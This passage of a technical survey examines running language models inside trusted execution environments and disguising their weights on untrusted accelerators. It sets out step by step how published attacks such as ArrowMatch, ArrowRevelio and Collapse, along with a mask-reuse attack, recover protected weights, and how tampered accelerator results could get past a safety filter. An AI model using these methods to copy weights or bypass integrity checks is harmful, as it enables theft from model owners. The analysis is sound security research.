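An alternative is to put the entire model in a device's TEE and let the protected software use the accelerator too. This leaves no weights exposed, and the developer does not have to decide which ones to protect.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Overhead of Running Neural Networks in OP-TEE*, trained a network of about 52,500 weights to read handwritten digits on a Raspberry Pi. OP-TEE is open-source software for TrustZone, and by default it left about 30 MB for trusted programs on that machine. Training inside the TEE was only 10% to 14% slower. To save memory, the researchers then kept only part of the network in the TEE and swapped layers in and out of encrypted storage, which made training up to about 30 times slower. Their code moved some layers unnecessarily, and training has to write changed weights back to storage,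 a step that answering a question doesn't require. They also raised a trusted program's memory to 250 MB by changing settings, so the small limits that researchers usually quote for TrustZone depend partly on how the device is configured.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TZ-LLM*, ran four complete language models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters in TrustZone. They stored each weight in 8 bits, so the largest model took up 7.9 GB. TrustZone can protect only eight regions of memory, and each must be one unbroken stretch. On a busy device, the operating system has to move other programs' data to create such a stretch. Moving this data, starting the software, and reading and decrypting the weights together delayed the largest model's start by 11.6 seconds.

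Phones often contain a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip for this kind of arithmetic, but manufacturers normally reserve it for the ordinary operating system, so the TEE cannot use it. Without the NPU, the largest model needed 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. Wang and colleagues wrote a small driver that lets the TEE take over the NPU for protected jobs. Because a language model uses its weights in a fixed order, they also had the TEE fetch and decrypt later layers while the processor and the NPU worked on earlier ones.

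With both changes, the protected models generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly than unprotected ones. The wait for the first token was 5.2% to 28.3% longer than for an unprotected model that also loaded its weights from storage. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, the wait was up to 8.5 times as long, but 13% to 19% longer for 512-token prompts. For a phone assistant that answers short requests, the worst-case wait matters more than the generation speed.

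*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for an unbroken stretch of memory. It protects memory in small pages, which the ordinary operating system can still allocate and reclaim but can no longer read. Allocating 8 GB took 0.57 seconds instead of 6.44. On a board with 16 GB of memory, models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters generated text about 3% more slowly than without protection. The NPU again made the largest difference. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a 128-token prompt, the computation before the first token took 30.06 seconds on the processor in the TEE and 1.94 seconds on an unprotected NPU.

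These overheads are far below those of the split designs that Saini and colleagues and Nayan and colleagues timed, although the hardware differs too much for a direct comparison. The drawback is memory use. Wu and colleagues found that a OnePlus 12 phone with 16 GB was already using 8.83 GB just after starting up, while the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model need about 7.5 GB. When they permanently reserved 8 GB for the model on their test board, a database on the same machine slowed by more than 40%. Both systems also need the device maker's cooperation, because trusted code must run in TrustZone, and neither is designed to resist physical attacks. Wang and colleagues point out that TrustZone does not encrypt its memory, which matters when the attacker owns the phone.

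Arm's CCA would avoid both the memory restriction and the need for the device maker's cooperation. Abdollahi and colleagues ran eight complete models in its Realms, from a 9 MB version of AlexNet to the 1,169 MB TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. The overhead was between 17% and 22% for all eight and did not grow with size over this range. It was 20% for AlexNet and 18% for TinyLlama.

However, Abdollahi and colleagues had no CCA hardware. They counted instructions on Arm's software simulator, which does not reproduce the timing of caches and memory, and they warn that the percentages do not predict performance on real devices. They also ran their models on the processor alone, which is slow for models as large as 8 billion parameters. Later that year, *CAEC* (2025) still checked compatibility on the simulator and measured speed, including for language models, on an ordinary Arm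 board. *AgenTEE* (2026) proposes using Realms to run language-model agents on Arm devices.

### A trillion parameters

Mixture-of-experts models make a trillion parameters more practical by using only some of them at a time. Parts of each layer contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component selects a few of them for each token. *Large Language Models for Computer-Aided Design* (2025), a survey, describes Meta's Llama 4 as activating only a subset of its experts during use.

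A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, would need about as much arithmetic per token as a 50-billion-parameter model. At the speed Saini and colleagues measured, a TEE that did all of this arithmetic would take about a minute per token, compared with about 20 minutes if every weight were active. But the machine would still have to store all the weights, which take up 2 TB at 16 bits each or 1 TB at 8 bits, while even the best-equipped common smartphones have at most 24 GB of memory.

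Keeping inactive experts in encrypted storage would reduce the memory requirement, but TZ-LLM relies on a predictable loading order. The TEE cannot know the full order in advance because the text determines which experts each token needs. After a wrong guess, the system would have to wait for storage in the middle of a token. Wang and colleagues keep all the weights in memory while their system generates text. Wu and colleagues consider their design compatible with mixture-of-experts models and suggest managing memory by expert, but their prototype supports only the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, and they tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

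Split designs on servers face a similar problem because each expert has its own matrices. A TEE that calculates the effects of its masks in advance needs a separate set of results for every expert, including rarely used ones. If it uses fresh masks instead, batching many users' tokens saves less reading of weights, because different tokens may need different experts. A mixture of experts therefore reduces the TEE's arithmetic roughly in proportion to the active weights, but the secrets the TEE must store still grow with the total number of weights.

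## Disguising a language model's weights on an untrusted chip

A weight-obfuscation scheme gives the accelerator a disguised matrix *W̃* in place of *W*, and the TEE converts the returned product *XW̃* back into *XW*. Published schemes differ mainly in the secrets they use to disguise *W*.

The safest disguise adds a table of random numbers *R*, as large as *W*, to give *W̃* = *W* + *R*. The accelerator then holds what looks like noise and returns *XW* + *XR*. The TEE has to subtract *XR* to get *XW*, but it can't calculate *XR* in advance because *X* changes with every prompt. As with fresh masks on the data, calculating *XR* takes as much arithmetic as the multiplication the TEE was trying to offload.

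A practical scheme therefore needs secrets with some regular structure, so that undoing the disguise takes little computation. Attackers have repeatedly used that structure to undo the disguise without the secrets.

### Four building blocks

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that the weight transformations in seven published schemes are built from four operations. The table gives each operation for an *n* × *n* matrix and an input of *m* tokens.

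| Building block | Disguised matrix | How the TEE recovers *XW* | Arithmetic for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation: Π shuffles the columns | *W*Π | *XW̃*Π⁻¹ | None, only moving numbers |
| Scaling: *D* multiplies each column by its own secret number | *WD* | *XW̃D*⁻¹ | *m* × *n* divisions |
| Sparse mask: *S* is zero except in a few places | *W* + *S* | *XW̃* − *XS* | *m* × the number of non-zero entries |
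| Low-rank mask: *A* and *B* each have *n* rows and only *r* columns | *W* + *AB*ᵀ | *XW̃* − (*XA*)*B*ᵀ | About 2 × *m* × *n* × *r* |
| For comparison, a full random mask | *W* + *R* | *XW̃* − *XR* | *m* × *n*² |

The low-rank mask changes every weight, as a full random mask does, but the TEE builds it from very few secret columns. When *r* is 1, every column of the mask is a multiple of one secret column, so the TEE can multiply *X* by that column and scale the result instead of doing a full matrix multiplication.

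For a matrix with 4,096 columns, a full random mask requires the TEE to do about 16.8 million multiplications per token. A sparse mask that changes 1% of the weights, as in the Magnitude scheme from the image experiments, requires about 168,000. A rank-one mask requires about 8,000, and scaling requires 4,096 divisions.

Recovering the result takes little compute compared with doing the whole multiplication inside the TEE. Zhou and colleagues timed this step on a 768 × 768 matrix from BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters. Undoing the scaling took 0.87 milliseconds, removing a rank-one mask took 3.05 and reversing a permutation took 4.12, while the GPU needed only about 0.25 milliseconds for the multiplication. They wrote their TEE program in Python, so a careful implementation would be much faster, but the accelerator will usually have to wait for the TEE.

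### Columns that keep their direction

Several schemes each relied on a single technique. TransLinkGuard shuffles the columns of the weight matrices, using a different order in different layers. SOTER multiplies each layer it exposes by a secret number. TSQP is for quantised models, which store weights as small whole numbers to save space, and it keeps the scale factors in the TEE. Zhou and colleagues complain that designers in this field typically declared a scheme secure after showing that a few obvious ways to reverse its disguise failed.

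A toy matrix with two rows shows what those tests missed. Each column can be drawn as an arrow on paper. Suppose the columns in the public checkpoint are (4, 3) and (−1, 2), which point at 37° and 117° from the horizontal. Fine-tuning on private data moves them slightly, to (4.1, 2.9) and (−1.1, 2.0), at 35° and 119°. The TEE multiplies the 35° arrow by 7 and the 119° arrow by 3, then swaps their order, so the accelerator holds (−3.3, 6.0) and (28.7, 20.3).

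None of those numbers resembles the public ones, but the arrows still point at 119° and 35°, because neither multiplying both coordinates by the same positive number nor swapping two arrows changes an arrow's direction. An attacker who knows the public checkpoint can match each disguised arrow to the public arrow that points in nearly the same direction, which reveals the shuffle. Only the lengths remain unknown. The arrow (28.7, 20.3) is about 7.03 times as long as its public counterpart, and dividing by 7.03 gives (4.08, 2.89), which is already closer to the private column than the public one was.

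In a real model, each column has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and unrelated columns are nearly always close to right angles with each other. The correct match therefore stands out more clearly than it would among arrows drawn on paper, where two unrelated arrows can easily point the same way by chance.

In *Game of Arrows* (USENIX Security 2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues turned this observation into an attack called ArrowMatch. It measures the angle between every public column and every disguised one, infers the shuffle from the closest matches, and uses labelled answers from the protected model to correct the columns' lengths. It defeated five lightweight schemes.

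*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported that disguised weights stay statistically close to their public starting point, and used this to break existing schemes of this kind. Four of the five researchers had also worked on TSQP, an earlier such scheme. LoRO instead covers the whole matrix with a low-rank mask and changes the secrets from time to time. The paper reported that a thief then got 0.94 times a reference accuracy, against at least 3.37 times for earlier schemes. It also reported that the model took 1.49 times as long to run, compared with 112 times inside the TEE.

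### ArrowCloak and its shared mask

Wang, Dong and colleagues proposed their own remedy, ArrowCloak, which combines three of the building blocks. It multiplies each private column *w*ᵢ by a secret number *p*ᵢ, adds a secret multiple *q*ᵢ of a mask column *v*, and finally shuffles the columns:

disguised column = *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ*v*

The TEE adds the private columns in secret proportions to make *v*. Since the amount of mask differs from column to column, the columns' directions change by different angles, and ArrowMatch did little better than an attacker who ignores the weights. Recovery still takes little compute because the TEE needs only one product, *Xv*, for the whole matrix. On a real SGX processor, Wang, Dong and colleagues measured 2.83 times less overhead than running the whole model in the enclave.

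The scheme is efficient because it uses one mask column for the entire matrix, but this leaks information. In a simplified version of the toy example, without scaling or shuffling, the mask points horizontally. The TEE adds 10 to the horizontal coordinate of one private arrow and 6 to the other, giving (14.1, 2.9) and (4.9, 2.0). The arrows now point at 12° and 22°, far from the public arrows' 37° and 117°. But their vertical coordinates are still 2.9 and 2.0, close to the public 3 and 2, because the mask only moves arrows horizontally, however much of it the TEE adds. An attacker who knows the mask's direction can ignore that direction and compare what is left with the public arrows.

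With 768 coordinates, 767 are left, and unknown scaling doesn't change the proportions between them. If there were only two coordinates, the one left would be hard to interpret because of the unknown scaling.

The attacker can find the mask's direction from the disguised matrix alone. If thousands of masked columns were plotted as arrows, their tips would form a long streak along that direction. Any low-rank mask large enough to be useful produces this streak, because the columns of an ordinary weight matrix spread over hundreds of directions while the masks all add to the same one. Masks about as long as the columns they hide therefore make that direction the strongest in the matrix.

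### ArrowRevelio

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, built an attack on that streak in August 2026. Their method, ArrowRevelio, treats each disguised matrix separately:

1. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the directions along which a table of numbers varies most, to estimate the mask's direction.
2. It removes that direction from the disguised columns and from the public ones.
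3. It measures the angle between every pair of remaining columns and chooses the one-to-one matching with the best total score.
4. For each matched pair, it estimates the scale and the amount of mask, subtracts the mask and divides by the scale.

The last step starts from the disguised column and uses the public one only to estimate the two secret numbers. This preserves the small changes from private training, which are what the thief wants. Unlike ArrowMatch, the attack needs no queries to the protected model and no training data.

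In BERT-base, GPT-2 and an image classifier, the estimated mask direction was within 0.032° of the true one. Liu and colleagues then ran the full attack on six combinations of model and task and recovered 99.92% to 100% of the hidden correspondences between public and disguised columns. For the three classifiers, the protected model and the copy can be compared directly.

| Model and task | Correspondences recovered | Accuracy of the protected model | Accuracy of the copy | Same answer from both |
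|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, image classification | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, positive or negative sentences | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, positive or negative sentences | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

A copied model that outlines polyps in medical images agreed with the original on 98.35% of its output. Copies of two image generators are harder to judge, since they produced the same main subject as the originals but different accessories and backgrounds. These differences may arise because small errors build up over the many steps of generating a picture.

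### The appeal to Learning with Errors

Besides testing ArrowCloak, Wang, Dong and colleagues argued that recovering its secrets would be as hard as solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that underlies many encryption schemes.

LWE starts from a secret list of numbers, *s*. Each clue consists of a random list *a* and a number

*b* = *a* · *s* + *e* (mod *q*)

where *a* · *s* multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, *e* is a small random error, and "mod *q*" means that the total wraps around at *q*, as hours do on a clock. Without the errors, anyone could find *s* by solving simultaneous equations. With errors and wrap-around, cryptographers believe that no efficient method exists when the numbers are large enough.

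ArrowCloak's mathematics can be written in a similar form. The public matrix equals the disguised matrix times the inverse of the secret transformation, plus the difference between the public and private weights. The public matrix corresponds to *b*, the disguised matrix to *a*, the inverse transformation to *s*, and the difference, which comes from fine-tuning, to *e*.

Liu and colleagues object that this argument runs in the wrong direction. To show that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE is to solve, a designer has to prove that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Writing ArrowCloak in LWE notation shows at most that an LWE solver could break ArrowCloak. That doesn't establish that ArrowCloak is secure, because easy problems can be written in the same notation.

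The equation also stops holding once the weights are converted to whole numbers. The conversion multiplies every matrix by the same large factor and then rounds the result. A product of two such matrices therefore contains the factor squared, while the other terms contain it only once, and the argument includes no step to correct this.

Standard LWE also requires *a* to be uniformly random and the error to be independent of it, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the same private weights. Wang, Dong and colleagues checked whether the changes from fine-tuning follow a bell curve, as LWE errors usually do. When Liu and colleagues repeated the check, all 73 protected layers of BERT-base passed before and after rounding, but only one of 48 layers passed in the image classifier and none passed in the image generators. The BERT result matters more, because ArrowRevelio recovered every correspondence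 even though the model met the stated conditions.

A similar objection appeared on 31 July 2026 in the preprint of MOSAIC, a rival system by Chiang, Zingg, Kostiainen and Capkun. According to Liu and colleagues, its appendix shows that replacing the fine-tuning changes with fresh random noise produces visibly different output, so the argument is wrong to treat the two as interchangeable. The preprint did not try to recover any weights. A faulty proof leaves open whether a scheme is secure, but ArrowRevelio settled that question for ArrowCloak.

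### Masks with more directions

An obvious fix is to use many mask directions instead of one. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-base, whose columns have 768 entries, with masks of rank 64 to 512. They also calculated how much arithmetic the TEE would need to undo each mask, as a share of the arithmetic it would need to do all the protected multiplications itself.

| Mask rank | Correspondences recovered | Copy gives the same answer as the original | TEE arithmetic, compared with no offloading |
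|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ArrowCloak) | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attacker could still tell which column was which even when the mask covered two thirds of the available directions. The copy got worse because the mask mixed with whatever the private weights contained in those directions. At rank 512, the copy agreed with the original no more often than chance on a task with two answers, but undoing the mask then took as much work as not using the GPU at all.

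For a square matrix of width *n*, undoing a rank-*r* mask takes 2*r*/*n* of the computation of the full multiplication, so undoing a mask over half the directions takes as much computation as the full multiplication at any width. If the protection depends on the share of directions that the mask covers, as it seems to here, this fraction is no smaller for a larger model. The agreement figures may also somewhat overstate the protection, because ArrowRevelio does not train its copy any further. A thief with a few hundred labelled answers could probably improve a copy that starts at 74% agreement.

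### Collapse

LoRO and ArrowCloak both change their secrets from time to time so that an attacker can't collect evidence about a single key. Zhou and colleagues used these changes to attack the defence. They also asked whether a better combination of the four building blocks might succeed where ArrowCloak had failed.

Algebra answers much of that question. Two shuffles in a row amount to one shuffle, and two scalings to one scaling. A mask that goes on before a shuffle is equivalent to a different mask that goes on after it. By applying rules like these, Zhou and colleagues reduced every efficient combination to a single form,

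*W̃* = (*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π

where *S* is a sparse mask and *L* a low-rank one. An attack that works on this form for all choices of the secrets therefore works on every such combination, however many layers of disguise a designer piles up.

Their attack, Collapse, needs several disguised versions of the same matrix, which a phone's owner can record as the keys change. The attacker first works out which columns in one version correspond to which in another. Suppose the low-rank masks have rank 2 and the attacker picks 32 columns from each of two versions. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns, the 64 columns contain only 36 independent directions, 32 from the weights and two from each mask. If one column doesn't match, there are 37. The attacker swaps columns in and out until the count reaches its minimum, which shows that the sets match, and then extends the matching to the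 rest of the matrix. This stage does not use the public checkpoint.

With four matched versions, the attacker can work out which directions belong to the masks and subtract them. The attacker then uses the public checkpoint to restore the original column order, estimate the scales and spot the few weights that the sparse mask changed. Finally, the attacker briefly trains the recovered weights on labelled data, at most 1% of the size of the original training set.

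Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on the weight transformations of NNSplitter (a scheme with a sparse mask), LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak, and on the combined form, using ten pairings of a model with a classification task. On average, an unprotected model scored 91.11% after the same brief training, and the black-box baseline was 62.51%. Copies made with Collapse averaged between 89.97% and 90.63%, depending on the scheme, so each disguise removed at most a small fraction of what the thief could gain. For LoRO, the copy scored 1.45 times the black-box baseline, while LoRO's designers had reported 0.94 times against the attacks they considered. Zhou and colleagues did not test SOTER, a scheme in the same family that uses only scaling.

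The same experiment suggests why these schemes had looked convincing. An attacker who further trained the disguised weights as they were got only about 40%, worse than starting from the public checkpoint. A designer who ran only that test would have concluded that the exposed weights were useless to an attacker.

Changing keys more often can make the Collapse attack more effective, because each change gives the attacker another version of the disguised weights to compare. Never changing the key would prevent this, but it would not protect ArrowCloak, because the ArrowRevelio attack needs only one version.

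### Mixing the columns

All four building blocks leave the direction of each column largely intact or easy to restore. Zhou and colleagues therefore proposed two more. One replaces each column with a combination of two original columns, so that no exposed column corresponds to a single private one. The other mixes the rows in the same way, which requires the TEE to transform *X* before sending it out. If *M* and *N* are secret mixing matrices, the accelerator multiplies *XM* by *M*⁻¹*WN*. *M* and *M*⁻¹ cancel, leaving *XWN*, and the TEE removes *N*. The full scheme first adds a sparse mask and a low-rank mask to *W*.

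Against Collapse, this reduced the copy's average accuracy to 62.23%, the same as the black-box baseline, compared with 89.67% for the best earlier scheme. Results varied, however. On one sentiment task, the copy of a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model still reached 1.31 times the baseline accuracy. In three other cases the copy did worse than the baseline, by as much as 22%. A real attacker could avoid those losses by discarding the disguised weights and starting from the public checkpoint. Counting those three cases as equal to the baseline raises the average to about 1.06 times the baseline.

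A more serious reservation is that Zhou and colleagues tested the new scheme against Collapse without adapting the attack to it. They state that they claim no general security for their proposal. Every earlier scheme discussed here also resisted the attacks that existed when it was published. Mixing only two columns at a time also leaves an attacker few combinations to guess, since a matrix with 768 columns has fewer than 300,000 possible pairs and one with 4,096 has about 8.4 million. Mixing the rows as well prevents an attacker from just trying the pairs, but nobody has yet published a serious attempt to get around that defense.

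The new operations add little to the running time, at least in a prototype whose other parts are slow. One BERT-base layer took 903 milliseconds with the extended scheme and 923 with ArrowCloak. With ArrowCloak, the GPU's arithmetic took only 6 of the 923 milliseconds, and moving data and the TEE's own work took nearly all the rest. At that speed, twelve layers would take about 11 seconds to process 768 tokens once.

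### From BERT to larger models

The largest model in the Collapse tests has 1.5 billion parameters, and the language models that ArrowRevelio attacked are smaller. However, the algebra does not depend on size. Wider matrices should even make a shared mask easier to find, because Liu and colleagues' analysis predicts that everything else in the matrix shrinks relative to the mask as the width grows.

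Attacking a larger model would cost more, but the expense would be negligible compared with the value of a frontier model. ArrowRevelio took 11.5 seconds to attack BERT-base on one computer with one GPU, and its running time grows no faster than roughly the cube of the matrix width. A rough calculation from these figures gives about two hours for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and two or three weeks for the 405-billion-parameter version. An attacker could shorten this by dividing the layers among several machines.

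The tests are less informative about what a thief would obtain from a general-purpose model. Both studies scored their copies of language models on tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Neither measured how well a copy writes, reasons or programs. ArrowRevelio's high rates of agreement suggest that its recovered weights are nearly correct. If so, its copies should also have the original model's other abilities. Collapse's copies rely on further training for a particular task, so their scores are weaker evidence about other abilities.

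Every attacked model was also fine-tuned from a public checkpoint, usually lightly. Liu and colleagues trained BERT-base and GPT-2 on the private task for only three passes over the data. Training for much longer on much more data would move the columns further from their public starting points, which should make matching harder, but neither study measured how far they would have to move for matching to fail.

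The attacker also needs the right checkpoint. When Liu and colleagues gave ArrowRevelio an independently trained GPT-2, it recovered 0.09% of the correspondences, and the copy's accuracy fell to 51.83%, about chance. An attacker can try several candidates and identify the right one because it produces much clearer matches. ArrowRevelio and ArrowMatch would have no reference for a model that wasn't derived from a public one.

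### What stronger disguises cost

In *SLIM*, a defence from 2026, Wang, Guan and colleagues write that existing schemes with security guarantees are slow because they consult the TEE so often, and that the fast schemes are insecure. MOSAIC belongs to the first, slower group. According to a summary on a news forum run by zkSecurity, it handles models of around 70 billion parameters, and its security is based on LWE and a related problem. Those models are far larger than any in the attacks on lightweight schemes.

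*Maverick* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a test of MOSAIC's published code on one trusted Nvidia H200 GPU and three untrusted ones. Three were needed because the masked weights took up about 290 GB. For each generated token, the untrusted GPUs took 479 milliseconds and the trusted GPU took 43, so a user would get about two tokens a second. Even if these timings are discounted because they come from a competitor, MOSAIC in this form can't run on phones, because it needs a trusted data-centre GPU as well as the untrusted ones.

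## Hiding data with reused random masks

The data passing between the TEE and the accelerator can reveal how the weights are disguised. In TransLinkGuard, the TEE adds a mask to each token's row of numbers before shuffling the row to match the weights. Without the mask, the machine's owner could compare the row before and after shuffling, see where each number had moved, and put the weights back in order.

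Saini and colleagues attacked a method of making these masks that takes little computation. Their attack needs no public checkpoint, unlike the attacks on disguised weights, so it could also threaten a model trained from scratch.

### Mask, offload and restore

Saini and colleagues call this kind of exchange "mask, offload and restore". The TEE sends the masked row *a* + *m* to the accelerator, which multiplies it by the weight matrix *W*. The TEE then subtracts the mask's effect, *mW*.

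*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) used this protocol to hide a user's data from the server processing it. Later systems, including ShadowNet and TransLinkGuard, used it to protect weights.

The TEE works with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as in Learning with Errors. Suppose they wrap around at 10, the data is 7 and the mask is 5. The accelerator receives 2. Any other digit could also have produced 2 with a different mask, such as 1 with a mask of 1. If all masks are equally likely, the 2 reveals nothing about the data. Such a mask is called a one-time pad, and it is secure only if it is used once. If the TEE used the same mask for two rows, an observer could subtract one masked row from the other to get the difference between the original rows.

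Calculating *mW* takes as much work as the offloaded multiplication, so Slalom's TEE does it before the user's request arrives. It encrypts the results and stores them outside the TEE, and it can regenerate each mask from a short seed. Each result is used for only one multiplication, so the machine needs a lot of memory or a fast disk.

Masking also takes time, even when *mW* is ready. *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments* (Narra, Lin and colleagues, 2019) found that Slalom was about ten times slower than an unprotected GPU on image classifiers. Masking 6 MB of data took about 4 milliseconds, and the classifier VGG-16 produces about 47 MB for each picture. A language model has less to mask. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 would need to mask about 1.8 MB per token, which would take just over a millisecond at the same rate.

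### Mixing a few stored masks

A TEE can avoid most of the work by storing a small number of masks, *K*, together with their effects. For each new row, it multiplies the stored masks by fresh random numbers and adds them up. Multiplication by a matrix preserves sums, so mixing the stored effects in the same proportions gives the effect of the new mask:

*m* = α₁*n*₁ + … + α_K*n*_K

*mW* = α₁(*n*₁*W*) + … + α_K(*n*_K*W*)

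where *n*₁ to *n*_K are the stored masks and α₁ to α_K are the random numbers. With ten stored masks on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Saini and colleagues calculate that the TEE needs about 0.7 MB per layer instead of 224 MB, and 0.23 milliseconds instead of 70.

Reusing stored masks cut the wait for the first token from 187 seconds to 3.61 seconds. With eight requests running together, the model produced 0.5 tokens a second with fresh masks and 18.6 with stored ones. Better code would narrow the gap, but even if the extra work for fresh masks ran ten times faster, the first token would still take about 22 seconds.

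A small example shows what the shortcut gives away. Suppose each row has four numbers and the TEE stores one mask, (1, 2, 3, 4). The data is (5, 1, 0, 2). The TEE multiplies the stored mask by 10 the first time and by 37 the second time, so the accelerator sees

- (15, 21, 30, 42)
- (42, 75, 111, 150)

Three combinations of the numbers are the same in both rows and in the original data, even though the two rows look unrelated. Twice the first number minus the second is 9, three times the first minus the third is 15, and four times the first minus the fourth is 18. The mask cancels out of these combinations because its second, third and fourth numbers are fixed multiples of its first. With a fresh mask of four independent random numbers, no such combination would stay the same.

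The masks in this example all lie on one line in a four-dimensional space, so they hide only one dimension of the data and leave three exposed. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a masked row has 14,336 numbers, so ten stored masks hide ten dimensions and leave 14,326 exposed.

Mixing the stored masks adds no secrecy. If they are truly random, the first ten mixtures of ten masks protect the data as well as ten fresh masks would, but every later mixture is a combination of earlier ones. Each token needs its own mask, so ten stored masks cover less than a tenth of a 128-token prompt. The attack results match this reasoning. An attacker who observed fewer than *K* masks recovered nothing, and one who observed *K* recovered the whole shuffle.

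### Recovering the shuffled weights

Once attackers know which few dimensions the masks occupy, they can ignore those dimensions and see where the TEE moves each number. That reveals the shuffle, so they can unshuffle the weights, which the accelerator already holds in shuffled form. Saini and colleagues timed this attack one layer at a time, using a single-threaded program and ten stored masks. The last column of the table gives their times multiplied by the number of layers.

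| Llama 3 model | Numbers in a masked row | Time per layer | Layers | Estimated time for the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 14,336 | 6.2 minutes | 32 | 3.3 hours |
| 70 billion | 28,672 | 25.4 minutes | 80 | 34 hours |
| 405 billion | 53,248 | 100.7 minutes | 126 | 8.8 days |

Each layer also has a second, shorter shuffle, which the measured times may not include. Judging by how the times grow with row length, it would add about a tenth to the total. A multi-threaded program would be faster, and even nine days is short compared with the months it took to train the model being copied.

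The copy is also exact, because a shuffle only changes the order of the weights. ArrowRevelio leaves small errors because it has to estimate scales and subtract an estimated mask. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the protected 8-billion-parameter model and the copy both scored 82.34%. The shielded version that customers use generated 18 tokens a second. The copy generated 240, about 13 times as many and the same as the unprotected model.

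### Conditions for the attack

Saini and colleagues measured the speeds on a real SGX processor but ran the attacks on simulations of the protocols. I expect this matters little for TransLinkGuard, because the attack relies on algebra and its running time depends mainly on the length of the row. The test at the size of the largest Llama supports the time estimate, but it doesn't show that anyone has copied a deployed model of that size.

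More importantly, the attacker must be able to feed the TEE rows of their own choosing. For one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the attack used 14,346 of them. The machine's owner can choose the rows because they control the accelerator that supplies them. Being able to type prompts isn't enough, because a prompt passes through many calculations before it reaches the TEE.

A TEE could check for suspicious rows, such as long runs of zeros, and slow down or stop if it finds any. Saini and colleagues did not test such defences, but argue that they would make the attack harder without fixing the flaw. A careful attacker might choose rows that look ordinary. To be sure that a row is genuine, the TEE would have to check all the accelerator's earlier work on it, including attention and the activation function.

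Saini and colleagues attacked a modified version of TransLinkGuard, which they call a "TLG-like system". In their version, the TEE mixes its masks from a small stored set. They added this feature because, they argue, the scheme would be too slow for large models without it. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) do not mention such a set in *TransLinkGuard*. They describe the mask as a one-time pad, and say that the model's provider can calculate *mW* in advance or the TEE can do so while idle.

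Their attack therefore breaks a fast version of TransLinkGuard, not the version its designers described. The designers, Li, Xie and colleagues, claimed negligible overhead, but they left out the computation that the masks require. They counted only the arithmetic that the TEE does while answering a request, about 0.01% of the total for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and did not measure running time. A developer would need to know how the masks are made before relying on either the speed or the security. The original version is also vulnerable to attacks on its shuffled weights when the attacker has a public checkpoint.

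### Integrity checks in SOTER and TSQP

An attacker might also alter the accelerator's results to get past a safety filter or make the model misclassify something. SOTER and TSQP guard against this with fingerprints, which are test rows whose correct answers are already in the TEE. The TEE mixes these rows with real data and checks the results the accelerator returns for them.

SOTER's TEE makes each fingerprint by mixing ten stored rows in random proportions, so all its fingerprints lie in the same ten dimensions. Saini and colleagues found those dimensions without sending any chosen rows. They compared two batches of recorded traffic, which had only the fingerprints in common. An attacker who knows the dimensions can recognise each fingerprint, answer it correctly and tamper with everything else.

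This simulation used random numbers from a bell curve in place of real data. Rows from a real language model share patterns, which could make the two batches harder to separate in an actual attack, though the weakness in the fingerprints is the same.

Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP-SEC*, use a check that keeps the secret inside the TEE. The TEE chooses a secret random list *z* and calculates *Wz* in advance. When the accelerator returns an answer *y* for the row *x*, the TEE tests whether

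*y* · *z* = *x* · (*Wz*)

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this takes about 18,000 multiplications per row, compared with 59 million for the full product. If the numbers wrap around at the prime that Saini and colleagues used, a wrong answer passes about once in two billion tries. The accelerator never sees *z*, so recorded traffic contains no fingerprints to recognise. This check covers only matrix multiplications, so the TEE would have to do the other steps itself or check them in another way.

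### The cost of single-use masks

A developer could keep TransLinkGuard's one-time pad and compute its effects in advance. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the stored effects take up about 0.5 MB per token at 4 bytes a number. At the single-threaded speed that Saini and colleagues measured, the TEE needs a little over two seconds to prepare them for each token. A phone left idle for eight hours could prepare enough for about 13,000 tokens, using nearly 7 GB of storage.

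That might be enough for a user who asks a few short questions a day, but one long document could use it all up, because prompts and replies both use masks. The TEE also has to keep a reliable record of the masks it has used, because an owner who could reset that record could make it reuse a mask.

This approach becomes much harder with larger models. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the effects take up 8.3 MB per token, and at the same processor speed the TEE could prepare only about 230 tokens in eight hours.

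Saini and colleagues suggest having a trusted server calculate the effects and send them to the TEE. This removes the slow arithmetic from the TEE, but the server has to do about 27% of the model's arithmetic on weights, because that is the matrix's share of each layer. At 20 tokens a second, the largest Llama would need about 165 MB of new mask data every second. Cars and robots that can't depend on a network would need to store this data in advance.

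Saini and colleagues found that storing more masks made the attack take proportionally longer but never made it fail. Memory also limits the number of masks, and they estimate that a TEE with 128 MB could store at most about 56 per layer for the 8-billion-parameter model. Choosing a random subset of the stored masks each time didn't stop the attack either, though the attacker needed more observations.

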